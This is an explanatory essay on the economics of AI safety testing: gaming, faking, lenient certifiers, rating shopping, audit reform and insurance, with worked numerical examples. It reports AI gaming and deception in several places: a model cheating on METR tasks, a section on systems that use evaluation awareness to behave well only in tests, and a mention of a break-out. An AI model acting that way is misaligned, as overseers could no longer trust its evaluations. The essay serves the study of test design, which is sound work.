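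His evidence comes only from simulations, and he tested no language models. Random samples are also unlikely to include rare disasters. To be 95% confident that a system fails catastrophically in fewer than one request in a million, an auditor would need to examine about three million answers and find no catastrophic ones. The auditor would also have to be able to recognise a catastrophic answer.

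## What changes when developers game the test?

In the previous section, a developer could raise its chance of passing a test only by making its system safer. Real developers often have an easier way, such as training the system on questions that resemble the test's. Gaming means spending effort to improve a test result without improving the safety that the test is meant to measure.

In the running example, a safe system passes 95% of the time and an unsafe one 20%, so an entry cost of 20 deters the unsafe developer and leaves the safe one with 75. Suppose the unsafe developer can spend 15 to raise its pass rate to 70%. It then expects to gain 70 − 15 = 55 before paying to enter, so the entry cost must rise to 55 to deter it. If it can reach 95% by spending 5, the entry cost must rise to 90.

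| | No gaming | 70% pass rate for 15 | 95% pass rate for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost that deters the unsafe developer | 20 | 55 | 90 |
| What a safe developer then keeps | 75 | 40 | 5 |
| Share of passing systems that are safe if the entry cost stays at 20 | 100% | 58% | 50% |
| Average gain to society if the entry cost stays at 20 | 38 | −4.5 | −12 |

(The last row treats the entry cost as a fee and subtracts what unsafe developers spend on gaming.) A regulator can leave the entry cost alone and accept a weaker test, or raise it for safe developers too, although only unsafe ones game the test. A pass still carries some information in the middle column, since 58% is just above the 55.6% that approval requires, but it carries none in the last column.

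If gaming costs g and lifts an unsafe system's pass rate to α′, the entry cost has to be at least α′R − g, where R is again the profit from approval. A safe developer that passes with probability π then keeps

(π − α′)·R + g.

A safe developer's gain therefore comes from any difference in pass rates that gaming cannot remove, plus the cost of gaming. That cost matters less as the prize grows. If approval were worth 1,000, a safe developer would keep 265 in the first case, about a quarter of the prize instead of two fifths. In the second case, it would still keep only 5.

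A refundable deposit helps the safe developer considerably in the first case. A deposit of about 183 deters the unsafe developer, which would lose it 30% of the time. The safe developer expects to keep 86. In the second case, both types fail equally often, so the deposit has to be 1,800 and the safe developer again keeps 5.

### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests with software that detected the tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The emissions controls worked fully during a test but much less well on the road. American regulators also relied heavily on the companies they regulated. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) quotes the US Environmental Protection Agency's explanation that manufacturers do most of the testing at their own facilities, after which the agency audits the data and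 runs some tests itself.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled some cars. It admitted the deception in September 2015, when regulators were threatening to withhold approval of its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software, which eventually cost the company more than 30 billion euros.

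The software resembled the second kind of gaming in the table, because it cheaply gave dirty engines nearly the same pass rate as clean ones. A stricter laboratory limit would have helped little, since the software could have run the emissions controls harder during the test. The road trial worked because the software could not detect the test. Volkswagen's eventual losses were enormous, but the company had presumably expected to avoid them.

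### Why the pass mark goes up

Perez-Richet and Skreta derive the best test for a regulator that knows developers can fake their results at a cost. The regulator wants to approve every system whose true quality is above some standard, and no others. Every developer wants approval, and faking a larger improvement costs more. Their proof also assumes that faking a big improvement in one step costs no more than faking it in two, and that posing as the best developer would cost a borderline developer more than posing as the worst.

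In an invented example, true safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, approval is worth 100 to any developer, and the regulator's gain from approving a system is its true score minus 60. If each faked point costs 4, a developer will fake at most 25 points, so the regulator should set the pass mark at 85. The developer of a system that truly scores 59 would have to fake 26 points, which would cost 104, more than approval is worth. The developer of a system that truly scores 75 fakes 10 points at a cost of 40 and passes. The regulator approves exactly the systems it wanted to, but only because developers whose systems truly score from 60 up to 85 cheat. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and prove that the best test has to induce it.

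The result depends on how much faking costs.

| Cost of faking one point | Pass mark | Who gets approval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | Every system at 60 or above, and no others |
| 4 | 85 | Every system at 60 or above, and no others |
| 2 | 100 | Every system at 60 or above, and some between 50 and 60 |
| 1 | 100 | Systems at 60 or above 80% of the time, and some between 20 and 60 |
| 0 | None works | Nobody, because the test reveals nothing |

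If faking each point costs a developer 2, the pass mark would need to be 110, above the maximum score of 100. A developer whose system truly scores 55 could fake the other 45 points for 90, win approval worth 100, and come out 10 ahead. To remove that incentive, the regulator has to give a system that honestly scores 55 a 10% chance of approval. If faking costs 1 per point, developers of very poor systems would also gain from faking a perfect score, so the regulator makes a perfect score less valuable by refusing one in five systems that achieve it.

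The higher pass mark costs safe developers money. With a mark of 85, those whose systems would honestly score between 60 and 85 spend an average of 50 each on faking, half of what approval is worth, and only those scoring 85 or more spend nothing. A safety agency might also dislike a rule that leads honest companies to falsify results. It could instead approve a system that scores an honest 75 with a probability of 60%, which is worth as much to the developer as faking 10 points and passing for certain. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) studies rules of this kind, which give nobody a reason to falsify, and credits them with sparing participants the burden of faking and levelling the playing field. The drawback is that the regulator turns away some good systems.

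Perez-Richet and Skreta also find that a regulator who can see how much an applicant has faked can mark results down in proportion, which makes faking less attractive even when it costs nothing. Without such detection, a test that anyone can fake for free is useless, whatever its design. AI regulators therefore have reason to look for evidence of gaming, such as training data that contain the test questions, as well as evidence of danger.

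### When skill at tests hides safety

A regulator can correct for faking fairly easily if all developers are equally good at it. The task is harder when developers differ in both their natural action and their gaming ability, as Frankel and Kartik (2019) call them in *Muddled Information*. A developer's natural action is here the score its system would get if nothing depended on it, and its gaming ability is how easily it can raise that score. A high score might reflect either. As the stakes rise, scores become more informative about gaming ability and less informative about natural actions. The paper also describes how showing the scores to an additional audience can make them less informative for the audience that already had them. A benchmark may therefore become less useful to researchers once customers and regulators start to rely on it.

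The regulator can respond by giving the score less weight. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, assume that the observed score is

x = η + m·β·γ,

where η is the natural action, γ is gaming ability, m measures how easy the score is to manipulate and β is the weight that the regulator gives to it. The more weight the score has, the more agents inflate it. The regulator wants its decision to match η as closely as possible.

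Suppose η and γ are unrelated, each has a variance of 1, and m is 1. The best prediction of η from the score then gives the score a weight of 1/(1 + β²), and the average squared error of the regulator's decisions is (1 − β)² + β⁴.

| Weight the regulator announces | Weight that the resulting scores would justify | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
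| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

A naive regulator gives scores full weight because they predict safety perfectly when nothing depends on them. Developers then game the test, which makes the regulator's decisions as inaccurate as if it had ignored the scores. If it keeps re-estimating the relationship between scores and safety and adjusting the weight to match, it settles at a weight of 0.68. A weight of 0.59 is better because it reduces gaming, which improves decisions more than the slightly worse use of each score harms them.

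The regulator has to keep the weight at 0.59 even though the data justify 0.74 once developers have submitted their scores. If it raises the weight, developers will game the test more next time. Customers who compare models by their benchmark scores have no way to agree to give those scores less weight. Frankel and Kartik make this point about banks, since any single bank that gives a credit score less weight than the data justify puts itself at a disadvantage.

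These results depend on strong assumptions that decisions vary linearly with the score, that gaming produces nothing useful, and that the regulator cares only about accuracy, not about what developers spend. There is also evidence against applying the theory mechanically. *Stakes and Signals* examines a natural experiment in Brazil, where similar students took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as an entrance exam for the country's top universities. The gap between richer and poorer students was wider on the high-stakes exam, which is consistent with wealthy students paying for preparation. Yet the high-stakes scores were also better at predicting how students did at college, so preparation can evidently go along with qualities that matter later. The same would hold for AI only if the developers that are best at preparing for safety tests are also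 the most careful, which nobody has shown.

A regulator with several measures can give them different weights. In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2025) studies an intermediary that combines several features of an applicant into one score. The most accurate score gives some features less weight than they seem to warrant, which discourages applicants from distorting them. It gives other features more weight so that the total is still right on average. An AI rating agency might, for example, give little weight to a public questionnaire and extra weight to a supervised attack on the system.

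Ball also finds that the decision-maker is better off seeing only the combined score than all the underlying data. If it saw the data, it would return to the weights that look best once applicants have acted, and applicants would expect this and game the test accordingly. This finding conflicts with the usual demand that evaluators publish everything. It also holds only if the rating agency shares the regulator's interest in accuracy, which a lenient auditor does not.

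### What has happened to AI benchmarks

Most evidence on gaming in AI concerns tests of capability, where companies compete publicly for the top score. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, ranks models by having people vote between two anonymous answers to the same question. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper, found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

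Choosing the best of many results inflates the score even if the system hasn't improved. If the scores of 27 equally good versions differ only because of random error in the voting, the highest will be about two standard deviations above their true level. An unsafe system given 27 tries at the test in the running example would have a 99.8% chance of passing at least once.

The same paper estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data the leaderboard's users produced, and found that training a model on such data could more than double its win rate on similar questions. A company with good access to the data therefore has a higher gaming ability in Frankel and Kartik's sense, whatever the quality of its underlying model.

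Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, whether or not anyone intended it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and concluded that it no longer measured coding ability well. The company examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Together, these faults mean that a model that solves a problem correctly may fail, while one that has memorized the expected answer passes. In the running example, π falls while α′ rises.

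Cheating can also leave testers unsure how to calculate a model's score. When METR estimated in June 2026 how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, it got three different estimates depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated, and it did not consider them robust. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 62.5% if testers leave out the affected tasks. A developer that can choose among these scoring methods has another way to select its best result.

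Gaming is harder to notice in safety tests than in these benchmarks. Programmers soon find out if a model with a high coding score writes poor code, but an undeserved safety score may go undetected for a long time.

### Several tests, or one long one

Regulators usually have more than one requirement, so they also have to choose the order of the tests. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (Qiu and Shan, 2025) gives the example of a bank that must meet standards for both liquidity and leverage. If the liquidity test comes first, the bank can buy liquid assets beforehand and sell them before the leverage test, passing both tests without meeting both standards at once. An AI developer could similarly pass a misuse test with a version of its model that refuses almost every request, and a usefulness test with a version that refuses fewer.

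Testing everything at once would stop this, but Qiu and Shan find that it is the best procedure only if applicants respond by improving rather than faking. The regulator can then set each test at its true standard, and anyone who passes both together is qualified. If applicants only fake, simultaneous tests at the true standards would still let some unqualified applicants through, so the regulator needs stricter pass marks whatever the procedure. Stricter marks also shut out some qualified applicants. The regulator can let some of them through by using an easier procedure, with tests in a fixed order that everybody knows.

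The conclusion holds for a regulator that approves no unqualified applicants and, subject to that, wants to approve as many qualified ones as possible. The model has two criteria, and the cost of changing one's attributes usually grows with the size of the change. AI developers surely both fake their attributes and improve them, so I would not take the fixed order as advice. Still, the result is a warning that measures that make cheating harder can also keep out honest applicants.

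Testing for longer also has limits. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models a principal who keeps an agent on probation and chooses from moment to moment how intensively to look for proof that the agent is good or bad. Good agents always make an effort. Bad agents can imitate them at a continuing cost, and while they do, the principal cannot tell the two apart, so the principal learns only if bad agents prefer not to imitate. A more intensive test makes both passing and failing more likely, which raises the reward for imitation. Beyond a certain intensity, bad agents start to imitate and the test stops working.

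Let H be what the agent gains from approval, F his payoff from rejection, V what he expects from continuing on probation and c the cost of imitating per month. The test produces passes for good agents at a rate ℓ_G and failures for bad ones at a rate ℓ_B. Bad agents do not imitate as long as

ℓ_G·(H − V) + ℓ_B·(V − F) ≤ c.

Cetemen and Dilmé describe this as an information budget. If the principal looks for passes and failures at the same rate, that rate can be at most c/(H − F). Suppose approval is worth 100 to a developer (H = 100), rejection costs it 50 (F = −50) and imitation costs 30 a month (c = 30). The rate is then at most 0.2 a month, so the average wait for a verdict is at least five months. If the cost of imitation halves, that minimum doubles to ten months.

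When imitation costs too little, waiting is no longer worthwhile. In the running example, approving a safe developer is worth 80 to the regulator, approving an unsafe one is worth −100, and each month of probation costs it 5. With these values, the formula gives a threshold of about 17 for the cost of imitation. Below that, the regulator does best to decide immediately, without testing. If half of developers are safe, that means refusing everyone.

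If testing is worthwhile, the regulator can choose which agents wait by choosing the type of test. A test that can only produce passes releases good agents sooner and leaves bad ones waiting, while a test that can only produce failures removes bad agents sooner and keeps good ones waiting. Safe developers would prefer the pass-only test, but Cetemen and Dilmé find that it appears in equilibrium only when probation places little burden on the regulator. Their model assumes that the regulator cannot commit to a future testing plan but must approve after a pass and reject after a failure.

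### When the system itself takes the test strategically

In all these models, a person or a company games the test. An advanced AI system could also do so itself, by behaving well in tests because good behaviour leads to deployment, even if its developer is honest. Researchers call a system's ability to tell a test from ordinary use "evaluation awareness".

An entry cost of 55 can deter a developer that knows its system is unsafe and plans to game the test, but not a developer misled by its own system, because that developer honestly expects to pass. Fees, deposits and fines act on the developer and don't change the system's incentives.

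In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) ask what a tester can learn from a system that chooses its behaviour strategically and can't be punished. The system is either aligned, and prefers the good action, or misaligned. A misaligned system gets 0 if it isn't deployed. If deployed, it gains R by taking the bad action and loses 1 by taking the good one. If it can recognise a test, it behaves well there and badly afterwards, so the tester can't distinguish it from an aligned system.

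Suppose that it cannot. The tester makes each test look exactly like the real task and runs fresh copies of the system, or resets it, so that it has no memory of earlier tests. This is the imperfect recall of the title. The system must then behave well with the same probability p every time, whether or not the task is real. If the tester deploys it only after N good actions in N tests, its expected gain is

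p^N·[(1 − p)·R − p],

which is highest when

p = N/(N + 1) · R/(R + 1).

The system cannot always behave well, because it would then be deployed but never take advantage of it, so it sometimes misbehaves and reveals itself. Chen and colleagues call this the screening effect. With R at 9, the formula gives the following results.

| Number of tests | Chance of a good action in each test | Chance that a misaligned system passes every test |
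|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% |
| 50 | 88% | 0.2% |

A misaligned system behaves better in each test when there are more of them, but it also has more chances to fail, and the second effect is stronger. An aligned system passes every test, so in this model the extra tests do not put it at a disadvantage.

The same uncertainty also disciplines misaligned systems in deployment. One that passes all 50 tests will still take the good action 88% of the time, because it can't tell that the task is real. A tester who can commit to a rule might therefore accept any system that behaves well in slightly less than 90% of tests. A misaligned system would then behave well almost 90% of the time in both tests and deployment. This policy is better if the harm from a bad action is less than nine times the benefit of a good one. For severe accidents, where the harm is far larger, the tester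 should screen instead. The model also contains only one real task, but a deployed system performs many, and a 10% chance of a bad action on each would be intolerable.

Chen and colleagues relax the assumption that tests look exactly like deployment. If the system gets imperfect clues about which of the two it is in, screening still works given enough tests, provided that every clue also appears in testing with some minimum probability. A single reliable sign of deployment breaks this condition. For instance, a system that behaved badly only after seeing news of events that happened after testing ended could pass any number of tests. I think this is the proposal's weakest point, because testers would have to imitate every feature of deployment that a system might use as a sign, including ones they haven't thought of.

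The tester can also keep the system uncertain without wiping its memory, by choosing the number of tests at random. Even a system that remembers every test then can't tell whether the next task is real. If the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, a misaligned system does best to misbehave at once, and the tester catches it about 99 times in 100. But the tester must be willing to deploy the system untested if the number drawn is 0. A tester that cannot commit to this will always want to test first, the system will expect that, and the tests become worthless. If the system cannot remember earlier tests, the tester can screen it without committing to a rule in advance.

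### What the defences cost safe developers

Secrecy, random selection and monitoring after release all make gaming less profitable, so the regulator can lower the entry cost again. We can compare them by how much a safe developer keeps under each. If the regulator instead just raises the entry cost to 55, a safe developer keeps only 40.

| Defence | Entry cost needed | What a safe developer keeps |
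|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 40 |
| Secret test | 25 | 60 |
| One exercise drawn at random from five | 20 | 75 |
| Monitoring after release, with a fine of 100 | 20 | 70 |

Under the assumptions in the secrecy row, a developer that doesn't know the questions can spend 15 and still have only a 40% chance of passing, instead of 70%. Safe systems also pass less often, 85% of the time, because their developers don't know exactly what the test requires. Secrecy is still worthwhile under these assumptions, but its drawbacks may be greater in practice, since a developer that fails a secret test cannot easily appeal or find out what to fix. A developer that runs the test on its own computers can also record the questions, so the regulator has to keep writing new ones or find a way to hide them from the developer.

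Random selection lets the regulator publish everything except which exercise it will use. If preparing for each of five exercises costs 15 and raises the pass rate by 10 percentage points, preparing for any of them costs more than it earns. The unsafe developer therefore doesn't game the test, and the entry cost can return to 20. Against the cheaper trick, which costs 5 and raises the pass rate by 75 points, the regulator would need 15 exercises. A larger pool doesn't help if one trick defeats every exercise, as Volkswagen's software would have defeated any laboratory test.

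The last row covers the case where monitoring exposes half of the unsafe systems that reach the market and wrongly accuses 5% of safe ones. A fine of 100 then makes gaming unprofitable, and mistaken accusations cost a safe developer about 5 on average. The cost could be much higher for a developer that has to hand over its customers' conversations or pay for the monitoring itself. Examining a secret random sample of real use, as deVadoss proposes, could limit that burden.

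Monitoring also has to find failures before they do serious damage. Volkswagen's cars were on American roads for several years before anyone outside the company properly measured their emissions, even though every affected car exceeded the limits on every journey. An AI system that misbehaves only when it recognises a particular opportunity could be monitored for just as long without showing a fault.

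## What changes when the evaluator has interests of its own?

In the examples so far, the evaluator (any outside body that tests, audits or certifies) wants to get the answer right. But developers often choose and pay their evaluators, and an evaluator that gives its clients failing results may lose their business. An unsafe system's chance of passing then depends partly on which evaluator its developer hires.

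Suppose one evaluator passes 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, like the test in the earlier section, and a lenient rival passes 95% and 70%. Both charge 20, and the regulator accepts a certificate from either. An unsafe developer will choose the lenient evaluator, because its expected gain is 50 there and zero with the strict one. Only 58% of certified systems are then safe, as with the gamed test in the previous section, which is barely above the 55.6% threshold. Society gains 3 per developer instead of 38, and a safe developer still pays 20 for the weaker certificate. If the lenient evaluator passed 80% of unsafe systems, only 54% of certified systems would be safe, and the regulator should ignore certificates.

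Safe developers also have a reason to shop around. If the lenient evaluator passed 99% of safe systems, a safe developer would gain 4 by switching to it, so the strict evaluator would lose its honest clients as well. A regulator that knew which evaluator was lenient could refuse its certificates, but not under a law that accepts a report from any qualified auditor.

### How much would a certifier choose to reveal?

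*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that sees a seller's quality perfectly and decides in advance how much to tell buyers. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that buyers pay whatever quality they expect. The certifier charges 50 and tells buyers only that the seller has paid. Buyers assume the worst of anyone without a certificate, so an uncertified seller gets nothing. Every seller therefore buys a certificate, and certified goods sell for the average, 50. The certifier collects the whole value of the market, and buyers learn nothing about quality. In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, buyers also assume the worst of sellers who stay silent, but there this forces sellers to reveal everything.

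If some goods are worth less than nothing to buyers, Lizzeri's certifier at least reveals whether a product meets a minimum standard, because certifying harmful goods would lower the price of every certificate.

A certifier in the running example has less reason to be strict, because approval is worth 100 to a developer no matter how many unsafe systems are also certified. It can certify every safe system and four in five unsafe ones, which leaves 55.6% of certified systems safe, just enough for the regulator to approve them. If it charges 100 per certificate, it earns 90 per developer, compared with 50 if it certifies only safe systems. Society gains 40 from the safe releases and loses 40 from the unsafe ones, so certification brings no net benefit.

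Lawmakers often respond to this problem by forbidding evaluators to charge more for a good result. In the example, such a ban helps only a little. The certifier can charge every developer 80 in advance, because a four-in-five chance of approval is worth that much to an unsafe developer. It would earn only 50 per developer by being honest.

This certifier has no rivals, and the regulator knows how lenient it is. Lizzeri found that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything, since a rival can attract the best sellers by telling buyers more about them. Competition has this effect only if buyers take into account who issued each certificate.

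### Shopping for a good rating

Credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in 2007 and 2008. The banks that issued the securities chose and paid the agencies. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models a market in which an agency shows an issuer its proposed rating and the issuer then decides whether to buy it. In the model, some investors take ratings at face value. An agency that inflates a rating earns a fee now but may lose its reputation, and with it future business, if the investment fails.

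The same trade-off applies to an AI evaluator. Suppose it earns 10 for certifying a system and nothing if the developer goes elsewhere, and an unsafe system has a 20% chance of causing an accident that would ruin the evaluator's reputation. The evaluator profits from passing an unsafe system unless its future business is worth more than 50. If the chance of an accident were 5%, that threshold would be 200. Bolton and colleagues similarly find that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings in booms, when failures are rarer and more investors take ratings at face value. A few years without a serious AI accident might therefore make evaluators more lenient.

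Competition can make matters worse in this model because it gives issuers more ratings to choose from. Shopping does harm even if every evaluator is honest, because a developer that consults three and publishes only a pass gets the same advantage as one that takes a test three times. Bolton and colleagues discuss making issuers pay before they see the rating and publishing every rating an agency produces. The AI equivalent would be to make developers register each evaluation before it starts, so that outsiders would notice a missing report.

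### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to fix such conflicts comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Gujarat already required many industrial plants to submit a yearly pollution audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 plants to a new auditing system for two years, while the rest kept the old one.

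The new system changed several things at once. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers visited a random sample of plants soon after the audits and repeated the auditors' measurements, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported many plants as just below the legal limit when their true emissions were above it. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

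More importantly, the plants became cleaner. A separate survey at the end found that average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group. The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear if the regulator learned their true emissions.

Because the researchers randomised the whole package, the experiment provides strong evidence that the package worked, but much weaker evidence about how each part would work alone. A government that copied only the random assignment could not count on the same results.

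### What carries over to AI

A state could copy the assignment and payment rules without knowing anything about AI. It could collect a fee from each developer, keep a list of qualified evaluators and draw one at random. The main difficulty is that only a few companies build frontier models and few organisations can evaluate them, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants. An evaluator might be lenient with a developer in the hope of winning other work from it, and a random draw might send a cybersecurity specialist to assess biological risks.

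Back-checks can also work for some claims about AI safety. A second team can repeat a prompt-injection test or check whether a company keeps the logs it says it keeps. But when two teams fail to find hidden misalignment, they may have missed the same fault. If evaluators earned more for agreeing with the second team, they would also have a reason to report whatever they expected that team to say.

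AI also puts more pressure on evaluators, because a false certificate is worth more to the developer. In the running example, an unsafe developer would pay up to 100 for one. If back-checks cover one evaluation in five and always expose a lie, an evaluator must stand to lose at least 500 when caught to be deterred from taking that payment. A small evaluation firm could be as judgment-proof as a startup developer, with too few assets to pay a penalty that large.

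Finally, owners of dirty plants knew how to reduce emissions, and the regulator could close plants that didn't reduce them. An honest report on an AI system might reveal a fault that the developer does not know how to fix. The report would still help a regulator with the power to stop the release.

### Rewards for catching developers

An evaluator may also neglect its work because good work is expensive. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model a market in which AI companies must hire private evaluators and the government adds a reward. A high-quality evaluator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a low-quality one never does but saves a cost of 1. Companies know which kind they face when they choose how careful to be, but the government can't tell the difference.

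The government could pay evaluators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Or it could pay every evaluator and take the money back from any that missed an unsafe company, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive. With a reward of 1.2, their formulas give the following profits for evaluators.

| What companies do | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
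|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never act safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Act safely only under a high-quality evaluator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because it covers companies that good evaluation can deter. Under a bounty, a high-quality evaluator deters its clients, so it catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses the 1 it spent. A larger bounty wouldn't help, because the evaluator still wouldn't collect it. Evaluators therefore learn to do poor work, and companies go back to being unsafe.

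Under the vigilant incentive, a high-quality evaluator keeps its reward because its clients behave, while a low-quality one loses its reward. If p is the chance that a low-quality evaluator catches an unsafe company, high quality pays when

reward > extra cost of quality/(1 − p²).

With p at zero, any reward above 1 is enough.

In simulations where 50 companies and 50 evaluators copied their more successful peers, the bounty had almost no effect, while the vigilant incentive made companies safer. The vigilant incentive did not make every evaluator careful, though. If companies become safe out of habit, a low-quality evaluator earns 1.2 and a high-quality one only 0.2, so evaluators lower their standards until some companies become unsafe again. Better detection isn't always an improvement in the model either, because above a detection rate of about 60%, evaluators start to deter fast, risky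 work that society would have preferred to allow.

The vigilant incentive relies on the government discovering what evaluators miss. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the government would need a strong monitoring capacity of its own. If it discovers a miss with probability d, the reward has to be more than 1/d times the extra cost of good work. If it learns of misses only through accidents, and a miss leads to an accident 20% of the time, the reward has to exceed five times that cost. No reward is large enough if the fault is never discovered.

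### The case for outside auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that publishing more documents cannot by itself justify trust, because much safety evidence is secret for good reason and takes expertise to interpret. It proposes giving independent auditors secure access to models, training records and staff, so that they can report conclusions others can rely on. The auditors would examine whole companies, including security and internal use, and their findings would expire when the facts behind them changed.

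They distinguish four levels of assurance. They recommend that all frontier developers meet the first, which is the best of current practice, and that the most advanced developers soon meet the second. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and they say that neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Audits in the near future will therefore still depend partly on what the company chooses to show.

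To limit conflicts of interest, Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI or certify products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These organisations would gain work if governments adopted the proposal, though that doesn't make the paper's arguments wrong.

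Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues for competing private certifiers because he thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly to a technology that changes almost weekly. The government would authorise several private bodies, which could try different standards and methods. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that met a certifier's heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. Ball includes safeguards to stop certifiers from lowering their standards to attract developers.

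This protection could weaken the screening that liability provides. In the running example, an unsafe developer that must pay for all harm expects to pay 200, so it does not release. If misuse by users accounts for more than half of that harm, a certificate would cut its expected payment to less than 100, and it would release. The certifier would then have to do the screening instead, while competing for the developer's business.

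### Should developers hire insurers instead?

Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that this competition would make certifiers more lenient, as it did rating agencies. Supporters of private certification reply that the government can revoke a lenient certifier's licence. Weil answers that a government able to second-guess certifiers' technical judgments would need certifiers much less.

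Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil replies that the laboratory earned its reputation in its early decades, when it worked for fire insurers that lost money if a building burned. Weil also argues that today's buyers of electrical goods insist on serious tests because they are usually the people a faulty product would hurt, whereas much of the harm from AI would fall on people who didn't buy it.

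His remedy is to require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers verify their safety claims. The developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but an insurer that underestimated the risk would have to pay the resulting insurance claims. The insurer could hire the same specialists as a certifier. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay.

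That last check is essential. Suppose an insurer promises to cover the full harm of 1,000 but has only 200. Its expected payout for an unsafe developer is then 40, instead of the 200 it would be if the insurer could pay in full, so it can profit by selling the policy for 50. The developer buys the policy, releases and keeps 50. Competition would then favour the insurer with the least money, much as it favours the most lenient auditor.

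Weil answers several practical objections.

- To the complaint that nobody has data on AI catastrophes, he replies that insurers covered satellites before any had a record of losses, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. They can charge more where the evidence is thin.
- AI changes quickly, but insurers write liability policies year by year and could reassess a developer when it starts a major training run or releases its model weights.
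- On political feasibility, he says that Congress could add the requirement to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 that would make the largest developers retain licensed verifiers.

The charge for thin evidence would work, in his words, as a "tax on opacity and misalignment". A safe developer with good records could lower its premium by disclosing them. A safe developer whose safety nobody can yet verify would still pay the tax, so safe developers would again bear part of the cost of screening.

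Weil concedes that premiums wouldn't reflect extreme catastrophes, since no insurer could pay for one. He suggests addressing those through continued public oversight and by making every frontier developer pay a share of the cost of any catastrophe that one of them causes. He also argues that mostly the same precautions, such as tighter security and containment, prevent both ordinary losses and catastrophes. This is plausible for a break-out like the one at OpenAI in July. It is less convincing for a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do great damage, because the developer's insurer would see no small losses to learn from.

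Where a second team can repeat an AI test, a government could instead supervise private evaluators as Gujarat did, without making insurers the verifiers.

### Who chooses, pays and checks today?

Illinois was the first state to require audits of large frontier developers. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The engrossed text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires these developers to retain an auditor every year from 2028. The developer may pay the auditor, but not according to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to the unredacted documents and whatever else it reasonably needs. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report.

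The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law, including its requirement to follow a safety framework the developer wrote itself. A careless developer could therefore write an undemanding framework, follow it and pass an honest audit. The audit can still catch a developer that promises strict precautions and doesn't take them.

California's SB 813 is now law (Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026), although Weil wrote in July that it had failed. The legislative record in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that the Senate accepted an amended version on 30 August by 37 votes to none, and that the governor signed it on 9 September.

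An early version of the bill would have had courts presume that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff showed otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The enacted law drops that presumption, so Weil's objection to a liability shield doesn't apply to it. Audits are voluntary, and a court may treat one that follows the law's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A state agency has until 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organisations. These organisations may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fees don't depend on the results.

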